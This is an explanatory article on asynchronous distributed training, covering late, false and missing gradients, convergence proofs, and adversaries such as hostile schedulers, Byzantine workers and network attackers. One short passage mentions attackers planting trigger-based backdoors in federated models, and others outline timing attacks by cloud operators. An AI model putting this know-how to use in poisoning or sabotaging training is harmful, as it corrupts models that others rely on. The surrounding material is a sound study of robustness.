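# Asynchronous distributed training with late, false or missing gradients

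## What does asynchronous training do, and how can its gradients be late, false or missing?

In asynchronous distributed training, many machines train a neural network at once without waiting for each other. Each machine uses its share of the data to compute how the network should change, and a central server applies that change as soon as it arrives. Tsitsiklis and colleagues published an early proof that the method converges in 1986. Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues write in *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays* (2022) that the method has been most popular in reinforcement learning and federated learning. In federated learning, phones or institutions train a common model while keeping their data to themselves.

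Underneath lies stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, which Robbins and Monro introduced in 1951. A network's behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters; write x for the whole list. A loss function f(x) measures how badly the network with parameters x does on average over the data. The gradient ∇f(x) is a list of the same length that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter grows, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over all the data for every step would cost far too much. SGD instead draws a few examples at random, computes a gradient g(x) from those alone, and takes the step

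x_(t+1) = x_t − η · g(x_t)

where x_t is the model after t updates and η (eta), the step size, sets how far each step goes.

### The cost of waiting

Training large models requires thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) working in parallel. In the simplest arrangement, each worker holds a full copy of the model and computes gradients on its own examples, and a server applies those gradients to the master copy. In many clusters the GPUs average their gradients among themselves without a separate server, but the logic is the same. Synchronous training goes in rounds. In each round, the server sends the current parameters x_t to every worker, waits for all the gradients, averages them and takes one step, so the round lasts as long as the slowest worker takes.

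Overheating and network trouble slow down individual workers even in a cluster of identical machines, as Maranjyan (2026) points out in *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data*. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, reports an extreme case in which the time per step of a job on about 4,000 GPUs rose from about 4 seconds to more than 200. Training returned to normal speed once the operators had removed the slow nodes.

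In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) simulated how long 3,079 language-model training jobs, run at ByteDance in the first five months of 2024, would have taken without slow workers. Slow workers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower, and the worst jobs wasted 45% of their hardware. The delays usually came from uneven work, such as one worker receiving longer texts than another, and from pauses while software cleaned up memory. Broken machines explained little of the delay. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports a somewhat different result from a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs suffered from components that kept running but slowed down.

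Whether asynchrony helps depends on what causes the slowdown. Operators often split a large model into consecutive groups of layers on different GPUs. If one group takes longer to compute than the rest, every copy of the model has the same slow stage, and letting the copies run independently would not help. Asynchronous training also remains unusual for language models. Lin and colleagues report that operators have mostly avoided asynchronous SGD because they worry about accuracy.

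A synchronous server can also shorten the wait by taking the first m gradients of a round and moving on. *Do We Need Asynchronous SGD?* (2026) argues that this approach is close to the best possible. But by Maranjyan's definition, a synchronous server uses only gradients from the current model, so it can't use those that slow workers send afterwards, and they become missing gradients instead of late ones.

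### One gradient at a time

An asynchronous server does away with the round. Whenever a gradient arrives, the server applies it at once, sends the new model back to that worker, and the worker starts again. Other workers may have changed the model in the meantime, so the update becomes

x_(t+1) = x_t − η · g(x_(t−τ))

where τ (tau) is the gradient's staleness, or delay: the number of updates the server has made between the moment the worker received its copy of the model and the moment its gradient is ready to go in.

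Suppose worker A needs 2 seconds per gradient, B needs 5 and C needs 9. Suppose also that messages take no time and all three workers start from x_0. The first six updates are then as follows.

| Time | Sender | Copy the worker used | Model on the server | Staleness τ | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | A | x_0 | x_0 | 0 | x_1 |
| 4 s | A | x_1 | x_1 | 0 | x_2 |
| 5 s | B | x_0 | x_2 | 2 | x_3 |
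| 6 s | A | x_2 | x_3 | 1 | x_4 |
| 8 s | A | x_4 | x_4 | 0 | x_5 |
| 9 s | C | x_0 | x_5 | 5 | x_6 |

The last line is x_6 = x_5 − η · g(x_0). C's gradient correctly measures the slope at the starting point, but the model has made five updates since then. A synchronous server would have made one update in the same nine seconds. But that update would have averaged three gradients, and an average is less noisy than a single gradient, so comparing six updates with one overstates the gain.

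Staleness counts updates, not seconds. Mishchenko and colleagues give the example of one worker that needs a microsecond per gradient and another that needs a second: the slow worker's gradients arrive with a delay of a million, although almost every update in the run is fresh. Many theorems assume bounded staleness, meaning that no gradient the server applies is older than some fixed number of updates, τ_max. In this example τ_max is a million, which makes the assumption true and nearly useless. (Conventions differ by one. Maranjyan counts a fresh gradient as delay 0, as in the table; Mishchenko and colleagues count it as delay 1.)

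### What it means to converge

Whether an old gradient is still worth applying depends on how quickly the slope of the loss changes from place to place. The standard assumption is smoothness. There is a constant L such that, for any two models x and y,

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

where the double bars stand for length. With L = 10, a model that has moved by 0.01 since the worker took its copy has a gradient that differs from the old one by at most 0.1.

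A second assumption is about the noise from using a few random examples. For a fixed model, g(x) must equal ∇f(x) on average, and its expected squared distance from ∇f(x) must stay below some σ² (sigma squared). Individual gradients may be quite wrong, but their errors average to zero.

For a bowl-shaped loss, one can prove that training approaches the lowest point. Neural network losses don't have this shape, and finding their lowest point is in general intractable, so convergence here means only that the gradient becomes small. For any ε > 0, enough updates produce a model whose expected ‖∇f(x)‖² is at most ε. At such a point the average loss is nearly flat, so SGD has little gradient left to follow. The model may still be mediocre, or it may do well on average but badly on some rare kind of input, which matters when someone is trying to cause that failure.

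A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so workers on a slow network may send only part of it. Under top-k sparsification, a worker sends only the k entries with the largest absolute values, and the server treats the rest as zero. With error feedback, the worker stores the unsent entries and adds them to its next gradient before picking the k largest again. A small entry that keeps the same sign therefore builds up until it is large enough to send, so the server still receives it, but late.

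### Late gradients

Gradients are usually late because a machine is slow. Its delays are neither a response to the training run nor an attempt to influence it, and theoretical work usually makes this assumption explicit. Maranjyan, for instance, lets computing times vary with hardware and load but not with the optimization algorithm. One can picture the worst case of this kind as an oblivious scheduler, an imaginary opponent who fixes all the delays without seeing the gradients.

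An adaptive scheduler is much stronger, because it chooses the delays after seeing the gradients. Alistarh, De Sa and Konstantinov (2018) analyse one in *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory*. Their workers are threads, parallel strands of one program, that read and write a single copy of the model in memory. The scheduler decides which thread takes the next step, and it knows the algorithm and sees the outcome of every random draw before it decides. It may also permanently stop all threads but one, so gradients can be missing as well as late.

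Real delays do not fit neatly under either heading. If workers with longer texts finish later, as in some of the ByteDance jobs, then a gradient's arrival time depends on the data behind it, even though nobody planned the delay.

Whoever controls the operating system comes closest to being an actual scheduler. *Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) considers a customer who rents a cloud machine and trains inside an enclave, a region of memory that the processor shields even from the operating system. The cloud operator cannot read or alter the training data, the model or the computation. But it decides when each thread pauses and resumes, so it can stop a thread mid-step and release the resulting update at a time of its choice. It observes training indirectly, through memory access patterns, system calls and the time when the enclave finishes. For some attacks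 it also needs to know which examples share a label, which is possible when the labels are public. It therefore has more information than the imaginary oblivious scheduler and less than the imaginary adaptive one.

### False gradients

A gradient can be false without anyone intending it. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result and raises no error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) traces most of the cases seen in large training runs to latent defects that appear only under certain conditions or after enough wear. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe how the training program treats the wrong value as valid, so the error affects gradients and updates. They cite an estimate by Google's Gemini team that such events could affect training every week or two.

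A faulty chip can cause a large error even though it has no knowledge or intent. In the 16-bit number format common in training, flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a value by 2^128, provided the result still fits the format.

A malicious participant sees its own data and every copy of the model that the server sends it, and it can tamper with the data or the gradient. *SecureAFL* (2026), a paper on attacks in asynchronous federated learning, distinguishes two kinds of attack. Some try to ruin the model as a whole, for example by reversing the sign of each gradient. Others try to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally except when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

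Theorists prefer to study the Byzantine worker, which may send anything at any time, through malice or malfunction, because this avoids assuming a particular attack. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that this worker sees all the honest workers' computations. No phone in a federated network could do that, but a guarantee against such a worker also covers every weaker one. In a synchronous round, each worker contributes one gradient to the average, but an asynchronous server that applies whatever arrives gives more updates to workers that send more often. A Byzantine worker can exploit this by flooding, which means sending far more often than the others. Flooding also makes the honest workers' gradients staler.

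### Missing gradients

A gradient goes missing when a machine crashes, when a participant switches off their phone or doesn't send the gradient, or when an operating system never resumes a thread. Some servers also discard gradients as too old. While training runs, the server cannot be sure whether a gradient is missing or late, because one that has not arrived may still be on its way.

Whoever controls the network is best placed to choose which gradients go missing. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) lists jamming, compromised routers and the hijacking of internet routes as ways to gain this control. If the traffic is encrypted, the attacker cannot read the gradients, and with the usual protocols it cannot alter them unnoticed. But it can infer who is taking part and drop the messages of particular workers. It can also enrol as an ordinary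 participant and so receive the current model. By testing the model on a class of inputs before and after each round, and noting which workers took part when performance on that class improved, it gradually learns whose contributions matter for that class.

Severi and colleagues study training in rounds, where each change to the model mixes several workers' contributions. Under the plain asynchronous rule above, however, the difference between two consecutive models is exactly one worker's gradient times the step size. An observer who collected every version of the model and knew the step size could calculate each gradient without breaking any encryption.

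Each convergence theorem for asynchronous training holds under conditions that some of these parties can break. A theorem may require that staleness is bounded, that delays are unrelated to the gradients, that every worker sends what it computed, or that every gradient eventually arrives. The question is which theorems still hold under which faults.

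## Why does training on late gradients converge?

An asynchronous server rarely applies the exact gradient at its current model. Whatever the cause, one can write the vector it does apply as

∇f(x_t) + b_t + ξ_t

where ξ_t (xi) is noise that averages to zero and b_t is the bias, the part of the error that does not average out. A single inequality shows how much bias training can bear. It holds for late, false and missing gradients alike. They differ in whether b_t gets smaller when the server takes smaller steps.

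### One inequality for every kind of error

Smoothness limits how far the loss after a step can lie above what the slope alone predicts:

f(x_(t+1)) ≤ f(x_t) + ⟨∇f(x_t), x_(t+1) − x_t⟩ + (L/2) · ‖x_(t+1) − x_t‖²

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Now put in the actual step, −η(∇f(x_t) + b_t + ξ_t), and average over the noise (E marks an average):

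E f(x_(t+1)) ≤ f(x_t) − η⟨∇f(x_t), ∇f(x_t) + b_t⟩ + (Lη²/2) · (‖∇f(x_t) + b_t‖² + σ²)

For any two lists u and v, 2⟨u, v⟩ = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − ‖u − v‖². Applied to the inner product above, this turns the right-hand side into

f(x_t) − (η/2)‖∇f(x_t)‖² + (η/2)‖b_t‖² + (Lη²/2)σ² − (η/2)(1 − Lη)‖∇f(x_t) + b_t‖²

If η is at most 1/L, the last term is zero or negative, so leaving it out is safe. Then solve for ‖∇f(x_t)‖² and average over T updates. The successive losses cancel in pairs until only the first and the last remain, and their difference is at most Δ, the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible one. The result is

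average of E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ² + average of E‖b_t‖²

The starting term, 2Δ/(ηT), measures how much the model still has to improve, and it shrinks as training continues. The noise term, Lησ², shrinks with the step size. The bias term contains neither η nor T, so whether it shrinks depends on the source of the bias.

For a late gradient, b_t is the difference between the slope at the old model and the slope at the current one, ∇f(x_(t−τ)) − ∇f(x_t). By smoothness, its length is at most L times the distance the model has moved in between. The server made τ updates in that time. If no gradient is longer than G, each update moved the model by at most ηG, and so

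‖b_t‖ ≤ L · η · τ · G

If L = G = 1 and τ = 10, the bias is at most 0.1 when η = 0.01 and at most 0.01 when η = 0.001, so its square is at most 0.01 and 0.0001 respectively. The noise term is at most 0.01 at the larger step size and 0.001 at the smaller, because σ² cannot exceed G². A step size ten times smaller therefore reduces the bound on the noise term tenfold and the bound on the squared bias from staleness a hundredfold. But training takes longer. With Δ = 1, reducing the starting term to 0.01 takes 20,000 updates at the larger step size and 200,000 at the smaller.

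The usual compromise is to set η in proportion to 1/√T. The starting term and the noise term then both fall as 1/√T, while the staleness term falls as 1/T. In a long enough run, the staleness term is therefore smaller than the noise term, which SGD would have even on a single machine.

Now suppose an attacker shifts the average applied gradient by a fixed 0.1. The squared bias is 0.01 at either step size, however long training runs. This bias can put a floor under the actual error as well as the bound. For example, f(x) = x²/2 has gradient x. If the server always applies x + 0.1, the model settles at x = −0.1, where the squared gradient is exactly 0.01.

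The derivation assumes that the noise averages to zero given everything that has happened so far, including the arrival of this particular gradient now. A worker picks its examples when it starts computing, possibly long before the gradient arrives. Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi (2022), in *Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD for Distributed and Federated Learning*, point out that no model before the arrival depends on those examples, so they can treat the noise as if the examples were picked on arrival. This works only if the arrival time is independent of the examples, an assumption known as sample-arrival independence. If long texts take longer to process, gradients that arrive quickly are more likely to come from short texts, and their average is no longer the true gradient.

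### Elastic consistency

The bound on a late gradient's bias used only the distance between two models, so it doesn't matter why the worker's copy was off. Nadiradze, Markov and colleagues (2020), in *Elastic Consistency*, turn this into a general condition. Let x_t be the model with every gradient generated so far applied, and v_t the copy on which a worker actually computes. A system is elastically consistent if

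E‖x_t − v_t‖² ≤ α²B²

where α is their symbol for the step size and B is a constant that may depend on the system but not on t. Workers may compute on a somewhat wrong model, in other words, provided that the error shrinks in proportion to the step size.

By smoothness, the squared bias is then at most L²α²B², and the central inequality does the rest. Their theorem for non-convex losses has the same shape with larger constants. With α = 1/√T and T at least 36L², the smallest E‖∇f(x_t)‖² during the run is at most

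4Δ/√T + 6Lσ²/√T + 2L²B²/T + 6L³B²/(T√T)

The table below gives B for each kind of system. Here n is the number of workers, G² bounds the average squared length of a gradient, and γ (gamma) is the largest share of a gradient's squared length that compression can lose.

| What makes the copies differ | B |
|---|---|
| Delays up to τ_max, workers exchange messages | (n − 1) · τ_max · G / n |
| Delays up to τ_max, threads share a memory with d parameters | √d · τ_max · G |
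| Up to c crashes or missing messages, training in rounds | c · G / n |
| Compression with error feedback | G · √((2 − γ)γ / (1 − γ)³) |

These constants can make the guarantee weak for large models. For a model with a billion parameters, √d is about 32,000. A worker that sends the largest 1% of its entries can lose up to 99% of the squared length, and for γ = 0.99 the last row gives B of about 1,000 G. The theorem still guarantees convergence, but only after a very long run, because the rate contains B².

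The constant for crashes is small for two reasons. Every node draws from the same data, so the other nodes can supply anything lost when one crashes. The model also allows at most c missing messages at any point in the run. If a network operator drops the same worker's gradient in every round, the number of missing messages soon exceeds any such cap.

Nadiradze and colleagues also allow random or adversarial errors in the copy of the model a worker receives. The worker must still compute an honest gradient on that copy, so their result doesn't protect against attackers who send false gradients. A false gradient need not be the gradient at any nearby model, and the shift it causes doesn't shrink with α. They also assume an oblivious scheduler, which means that delays cannot depend on which examples a worker drew.

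The paper proves that for some bowl-shaped loss, if each worker always receives a copy as wrong as the condition permits, getting within a squared distance ε of the minimum takes on the order of (B²/ε) · log(1/ε) updates, so the slowdown can grow with B². This is in some tension with the paper's upper bound for such losses, in which B appears only in terms that fall roughly as 1/T² or faster. For a loss of fixed shape, the two results agree only if the gradient noise is about as large as B, so there is no reason to expect the B² slowdown in every run.

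One test of the idea used a scheduler that lets a machine start its next computation before it has received all of the previous update. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, tracked the share of the update that the scheduler required the machine to receive first. At a share of 0.8, training ran about 20% faster than under BytePS, a strong existing scheduler, without losing accuracy. The test used only two machines with one GPU each, so it is weak evidence of how the scheduler would perform on a large cluster.

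### Doing without a bound on gradient length

Even f(x) = x²/2 has arbitrarily long gradients far from the minimum, so no constant G limits the length of them all. Koloskova and colleagues call the assumption of such a limit unrealistic in many cases, because the true G may be so large that the convergence bound becomes useless.

One can avoid this by keeping the term that the derivation discarded. Between a worker receiving its copy of the model and its gradient arriving, the model moves by η times the sum of up to τ_max gradients. The noise in that sum partly cancels, so the noise's expected squared length grows with τ_max · σ² rather than τ_max² · σ². The true gradients in the sum may all point the same way, so they may not cancel. But for a late gradient, ∇f(x_t) + b_t equals ∇f(x_(t−τ)), so the discarded term contains the squared lengths of these true gradients with a minus sign. If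 η is at most 1/(2Lτ_max), this negative term is large enough to offset their contribution, and the remaining effect of staleness at most doubles the noise term.

The cost now sits in the limit on the step size. Putting η = 1/(2Lτ_max) into the starting term gives 4Lτ_max Δ/T. Leaving out L, Δ and numerical constants, the server needs on the order of

σ²/ε² + τ_max/ε

updates to bring the average squared gradient down to ε. With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, the noise accounts for 10,000 updates. A maximum delay of 10 adds 1,000, which hardly matters. A maximum delay of a million adds 100 million.

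### From the longest delay to the number of workers

The last figure comes from Mishchenko and colleagues' example, in which one worker takes a microsecond to compute a gradient and another takes a second. In 2022, two groups independently proved that, as one would expect, one stale gradient in a million doesn't ruin training.

Mishchenko and colleagues compare the server's model with an imaginary one, the virtual iterate. The server's model changes when a gradient arrives, while the virtual model changes as soon as a worker starts computing that gradient, as though it had already arrived. The two therefore differ only by the gradients still in progress. Each worker computes only one gradient at a time, however long it takes, so the distance between the models is at most (n − 1)ηG. Applying the central inequality to the virtual model gives a bias of at most L · η · (n − 1) · G, which does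 not depend on τ. For the two workers, this lowers the limit on the bias from a million times LηG to LηG.

With a fixed step size and bounded gradients, this gives an average squared gradient of order

nLΔ/T + √(LΔσ²/T) + (nLΔG/T)^(2/3)

Koloskova and colleagues reach a similar result by counting. Each time the server makes an update, every gradient still in progress becomes one update staler. At most n − 1 gradients are in progress, so total staleness grows by at most n − 1 per update, and the average delay can't exceed n − 1. In the six updates by workers A, B and C, who take 2, 5 and 9 seconds per gradient, the maximum delay was 5 and the average was 1.33, while n − 1 is 2. When one worker has a large delay, the others were updating quickly in the meantime, with small delays of their own.

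A fixed step size gives a rate that depends on √(τ_avg · τ_max) instead of τ_max, without requiring a bound on the gradients. With the microsecond worker and the one-second worker, τ_avg is about 1, so the number of extra updates due to staleness at ε = 0.01 drops from 100 million to 100,000.

To remove the maximum altogether without assuming a G, both groups let the step size depend on the delay. The version of Mishchenko and colleagues for non-convex losses uses, for a gradient with delay τ,

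η_t = the smallest of 1/(4Lτ), 1/(2nL) and √(Δ/(TLσ²))

A gradient that is a million updates old moves the model a millionth as far as a fresh one could, while fresh gradients keep their full step. The rate becomes nLΔ/T + √(LΔσ²/T), up to a constant, and the number of updates that staleness adds for the two workers falls to a few hundred. The server doesn't need to predict the delays, because it can measure each one when the gradient arrives.

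But a step size that depends on the delay again requires assuming that a gradient's arrival time is independent of its sample. The proof needs the average of step size times gradient to equal the average step size times the true gradient, which fails if certain examples tend to arrive late. Mishchenko and colleagues say the assumption would probably fail when training inputs vary in length, as they do for language models. Their theorem for fixed step sizes does not list this assumption, because the virtual iterate counts every gradient in full from the moment a worker starts on it, regardless of when it arrives. The proofs therefore require either a bound on gradient length or an assumption about timing.

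Both groups conclude that asynchronous SGD is better than waiting for every worker. For the same number of gradients, their bounds match those for a synchronous server that averages one gradient from each worker, and the asynchronous server processes more gradients per second because no worker idles.

### Ignoring the worst delays

Even the average delay can be misleading. *Faster Stochastic Optimization with Arbitrary Delays via Asynchronous Mini-Batching* (Attia, Gaash and Koren, 2024) describes a run in which roughly the first half of the gradients are fresh and the rest were all computed at the starting model. The median delay is 0, but the average grows in proportion to T. For T = 1,000, the average is about 374, and the run needs about 500 workers, nearly all of which deliver only one gradient. A convergence rate based on the average would be very poor, but the server could ignore the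 second half and do as well as an ordinary run of 500 updates.

Their rates use quantiles instead. Let τ_q be a delay that a share q of the gradients does not exceed, so that q = 1/2 gives the median. The average squared gradient is then of order

(1 + τ_q)LΔ/(qT) + √(LΔσ²/(qT))

For the run above, q = 1/2 and τ_q = 0 give exactly the rate of a run half as long with no delays. The median delay is never more than twice the average, so using the median instead worsens the bound by at most a constant factor and sometimes improves it by a very large factor.

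The method behind this rate keeps the model fixed until the server has collected B gradients computed on it, discards gradients from earlier models, and takes one step along the average of the B. The best B is about τ_q. After each change of model, at most τ_q of the gradients with delay at most τ_q can be out of date, so the server can fill a batch after receiving at most B + τ_q such gradients. The server takes fewer steps this way, but averaging B gradients divides σ² by B, which compensates for the fewer steps in the noise term. No worker ever waits, but the method is synchronous by Maranjyan's definition.

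Choosing B requires a bound on τ_q. A second version doesn't need this bound because it restarts repeatedly, doubling the number of steps each time and adjusting the batch size to match. It achieves the rate of the best quantile up to a constant for any delays, but it requires the values of L, σ and Δ.

Because the step is ordinary, the server can use other optimization methods instead of plain SGD. With accelerated SGD, a relative of momentum, Attia and colleagues get a staleness term of order τ_q²/(qT)² for smooth bowl-shaped losses, which falls faster than any of the staleness terms above. For losses like those of neural networks, their stated rate and those of the two 2022 papers are for plain SGD. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter separately, so none of these rates applies directly to such training.

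In a simulation on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, batching made almost no difference with 40 workers (84.6% accuracy against 84.5% for plain asynchronous SGD). With 640 workers, it reached 87.4% against 86.2%. The tested version also accepted gradients from the previous two models, since the strict rule discards much usable work. The paper also proves that the convergence rate of plain asynchronous SGD with one fixed step size must depend on the maximum delay, unless one assumes more about the gradients.

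### Throwing old gradients away

Maranjyan, Tyurin and Richtárik (2025), in *Ringmaster ASGD*, go back to updating on every arrival and add one rule: the server discards any gradient whose delay is R or more. With R = 1 it accepts only fresh gradients, and with R infinite it is the plain asynchronous server. For any R, a step size of min{1/(2RL), ε/(4Lσ²)} brings the average squared gradient down to ε within

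8RLΔ/ε + 16σ²LΔ/ε²

updates. This is the familiar rate with R in place of the maximum delay. What is new is that the server chooses R. They set it to σ²/ε, rounded up, which makes the staleness part about half the size of the noise part. A smaller R would discard more gradients without reducing the noise part, which the server has to pay for in any case. With σ² = 1, ε = 0.01 and LΔ = 1, R is 100 and the server needs 240,000 updates. The choice of R requires no knowledge of how fast any worker is.

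Counting updates says little about how long training takes, however. In seconds, their bound is of the order of the smallest value, over m from 1 to n, of

H_m · (LΔ/ε + σ²LΔ/(mε²))

where H_m is the harmonic mean of the times that the m fastest workers need per gradient. Tyurin and Richtárik had proved in 2023 that no method of this kind can do better in the worst case. The 2022 analyses give the same expression with m fixed at n, so that every worker counts, including those that do more harm than good.

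Adding slower workers can do harm, as the example of workers A, B and C shows. If σ²/ε = 1, the expression comes to 4 for A alone and 4.9 for all three, in units of LΔ/ε. The noise is so low that a single gradient is nearly as good as an average, and the slower workers mostly contribute staleness. If σ²/ε = 100, the expression comes to 202 for A alone and 127 for all three, so using all three is better. The server's threshold lets it achieve the lower value in each case, up to a constant factor, without first working out which workers to exclude. This remains true when speeds change during the run or a worker drops out for a while.

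When the server discards late gradients, it matters even more that arrival times are independent of the samples. Suppose half of the examples have a gradient of +1 and always arrive in time, and the other half have a gradient of −1 and always arrive too late. The true gradient is 0, but the server always applies +1, so the bias is 1 at every step size η. If the server applied the late gradients too, their lateness would cause only an error that shrinks with η. Taking smaller steps for later gradients can cause a milder bias of the same kind.

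### Workers with different data

Everything so far assumes that all workers draw from the same data. In federated learning, each worker has its own data, so a fast worker's data gets more than its share of the updates. If one phone sends a million gradients for every one that another phone sends, the server trains almost entirely on the first phone's data.

Mishchenko and colleagues assume that each worker's average gradient differs from the overall one by at most ζ (zeta). The rate is then the same as before plus a term of order ζ². This term is an error floor, present even without an attacker. Some dependence on ζ is unavoidable when delays are arbitrary. If the slowest worker holds the only data that matter, it may send a single gradient in the whole run, and no server can make much progress with one gradient. When the workers hold random portions of one large dataset, ζ² falls as the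 portions grow and may be negligible.

Koloskova and colleagues remove the floor by having the server send each new model to a worker picked uniformly at random. If that worker is still busy, the job waits in its queue. Over time, all workers receive equally many jobs, and training converges to a point where the overall gradient is zero. The researchers do not extend their delay-dependent step sizes to this case, because favouring quick gradients would again favour quick workers. They see the same bias in the common practice of inviting more phones than needed and discarding the slowest.

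Mishchenko and colleagues object that equal shares give the slowest worker as much work as a synchronous server would, so the method helps only if no worker is fundamentally slower than the rest. Koloskova and colleagues give a more favorable example, in which 900 clients need 10 seconds per gradient, 100 need 60 seconds, and ten jobs run at a time. Ten gradients then take an average of 15 seconds, compared with 42.5 seconds for a synchronous server, which has to wait whenever its ten clients include a slow one.

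*Ringleader ASGD* (2025) removes the limit on how much the workers' data may differ. The server keeps a table of the workers' gradients and works in rounds. In each round, it first collects gradients, then updates the model once per worker. If a gradient arrives at the wrong moment, the server saves it for later instead of discarding it. The method is optimal in time for arbitrarily different data, again up to a constant. In Maranjyan's simulation with 100 workers and a small network on two sets of small images, it converged faster than a synchronous method with the same theoretical guarantee. However, if the data can differ arbitrarily, the server cannot infer one worker's gradient from the others', so when a worker stops responding, its part of the loss is unknown.

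The table sets these methods side by side. "Same data" means that every worker draws its examples from the same source.

| Method | Delay statistic in the rate | Assumptions on gradients and data | What the server must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic consistency (Nadiradze and colleagues) | Maximum delay, through B | Bounded gradients, same data, oblivious delays | T, and L to check that T is large enough |
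| Fixed step (Koloskova and colleagues) | √(average × maximum) | Same data, arrival independent of examples | A step size tuned to the delays |
| Fixed step (Mishchenko and colleagues) | Number of workers | Bounded gradients, same data | L, G, σ, Δ, n, T |
| Delay-dependent step (Mishchenko and colleagues) | Number of workers | Same data, arrival independent of examples | L, σ, Δ, n, T |
| Batches of current gradients (Attia and colleagues) | One chosen quantile | Same data, oblivious delays | A bound on that quantile; L, σ, Δ |
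| Batches with restarts (Attia and colleagues) | Best quantile | Same data, oblivious delays | L, σ, Δ |
| Discarding above a threshold (Maranjyan and colleagues) | The threshold R; in seconds, the speeds of the fastest workers | Same data, arrival independent of examples | L, σ, ε |
| Delay-dependent step, different data (Mishchenko and colleagues) | Number of workers, plus a floor of order ζ² | Data differ by at most ζ, arrival independent of examples | L, σ, Δ, n, T |
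| Random assignment (Koloskova and colleagues) | Each worker's average delay, and √(average × maximum) | Data differ by a bounded amount; a worker's average delay does not depend on how often the server picks it | A tuned step size |
| Gradient table (*Ringleader ASGD*) | Speeds of the workers, in seconds | Data may differ arbitrarily | No problem parameters in the design of the algorithm |

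## What can an adversary do by controlling only the timing?

Suppose every worker is honest and only the scheduler is hostile. The scheduler chooses when each gradient arrives, but it can't change a gradient and must eventually deliver every one. It can easily slow training, but steering the model towards a result of its choice is harder. The convergence proofs rule out such steering only under conditions that real systems sometimes violate.

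### Slowing training with old gradients

Alistarh and colleagues demonstrate the slowdown with two threads and the loss f(x) = x²/2, whose gradient is x. Both threads compute the gradient at x_0. The scheduler then pauses the second thread while the first makes τ updates. Without noise, each update multiplies x by 1 − η. When the second thread finally applies its old gradient, the model lands at

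x_(τ+1) = ((1 − η)^τ − η) · x_0

With η = 0.1 and τ = 100, the first thread brings x down to about 0.00003 · x_0, and the old gradient then throws it back to about −0.1 · x_0. The scheduler can repeat this from there. Each cycle of 101 updates shrinks x only to about a tenth, which about 22 undelayed updates would achieve, so training is about 4.6 times slower. (The paper's own formula gives about 3.5, because it rounds the remaining distance down to η/2.)

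A longer delay wastes more updates, but the old gradient still moves the model back to the same place. The slowdown therefore grows in proportion to the delay, and a delay of 1,000 makes training about 46 times slower. Short delays don't work for the adversary. With a delay of 22, the old gradient would help training by moving the model almost exactly to the minimum. The paper's argument applies only to delays of at least log(η/2)/log(1 − η), which is about 28 for η = 0.1 and about 530 for η = 0.01, so the scheduler must hold gradients back for longer when the step size is smaller.

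An oblivious scheduler, which sees no gradients, could do this, and so could a machine that happens to be slow at regular intervals.

Alistarh and colleagues say that their bound also covers methods that adjust the step size to the staleness. It does in this example, but the slowdown is smaller. If the server divides the step size by the delay, the slowdown falls from 4.6 to about 1.5 at a delay of 100, and from 46 to about 11 at a delay of 1,000. Discarding the old gradient removes the slowdown almost entirely.

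Attia and colleagues prove a related result for any server that uses one fixed step size. In their example, τ_max + 1 workers all start from x_0, and the server applies all their gradients before it receives a newer one. On f(x) = Lx²/2 these gradients are identical, so the server repeats the same step. With L = 1, η = 0.1 and τ_max = 100, the model reaches the minimum after ten updates and is at −9.1 · x_0 after 101. Keeping η below 6/(L(1 + τ_max)) prevents such a large overshoot, but it makes training slow on some very shallow bowl-shaped losses, even without delays. So for every fixed step size there is a loss on which the average squared gradient over T updates is at least of order τ_max · LΔ/T.

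Every gradient in this example is fresh after the first 101 updates, so the average delay over a run of 10,000 updates is about 0.5. This seems to contradict the rate of Koloskova and colleagues, which depends on √(τ_avg · τ_max). Attia and colleagues explain that τ_avg in that rate also counts gradients still in progress when the run ends. Here, 100 of the 101 workers deliver one gradient and never return another, so τ_avg is about 100.

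### Small steps against an adaptive scheduler

Alistarh and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the damage, and they state it for an adaptive scheduler, which sees every random draw. They ask how many updates it takes for the model to come within a squared distance ε of the minimum at least once. Apart from a logarithmic factor and the allowed probability of failure, the answer is of order

(G² + 4√ε · L · G · √(τ_max · n · d)) / (c²ε)

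where n is the number of threads, d the number of parameters, and c measures how strongly the loss curves upwards. The server has to use the step size η = cε / (G² + 4√ε · L · G · √(τ_max · n · d)), which gets smaller as the permitted delay grows.

Earlier bounds grew in proportion to τ_max. The square root comes from counting how many later updates can miss a given gradient. A thread computes one gradient at a time, so it can't complete two very long computations within a short stretch of the run. Of any Kn consecutive computations, fewer than n can overlap with more than Kn others. Choosing K well limits the number of updates that miss a given gradient to 2√(τ_max · n). With ten threads and a maximum delay of 1,000, the limit is 200 instead of 1,000.

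The bound's dependence on d, the number of parameters, is a serious weakness for neural networks. With L = G = c = 1, ε = 0.01, ten threads and a maximum delay of 1,000, delays make the bound 41 times as large for one parameter and about 40,000 times as large for a million. Alistarh and colleagues reply that in practice gradients are often sparse (most of their entries are zero) and no adversary chooses the delays.

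The theorem also requires the loss to be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with curvature of at least c everywhere, and the gradient's length to be at most G. These two assumptions contradict each other over the whole space, because a strongly convex loss becomes steeper without limit, so the result makes sense only if the model stays in a bounded region. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses aren't strongly convex.

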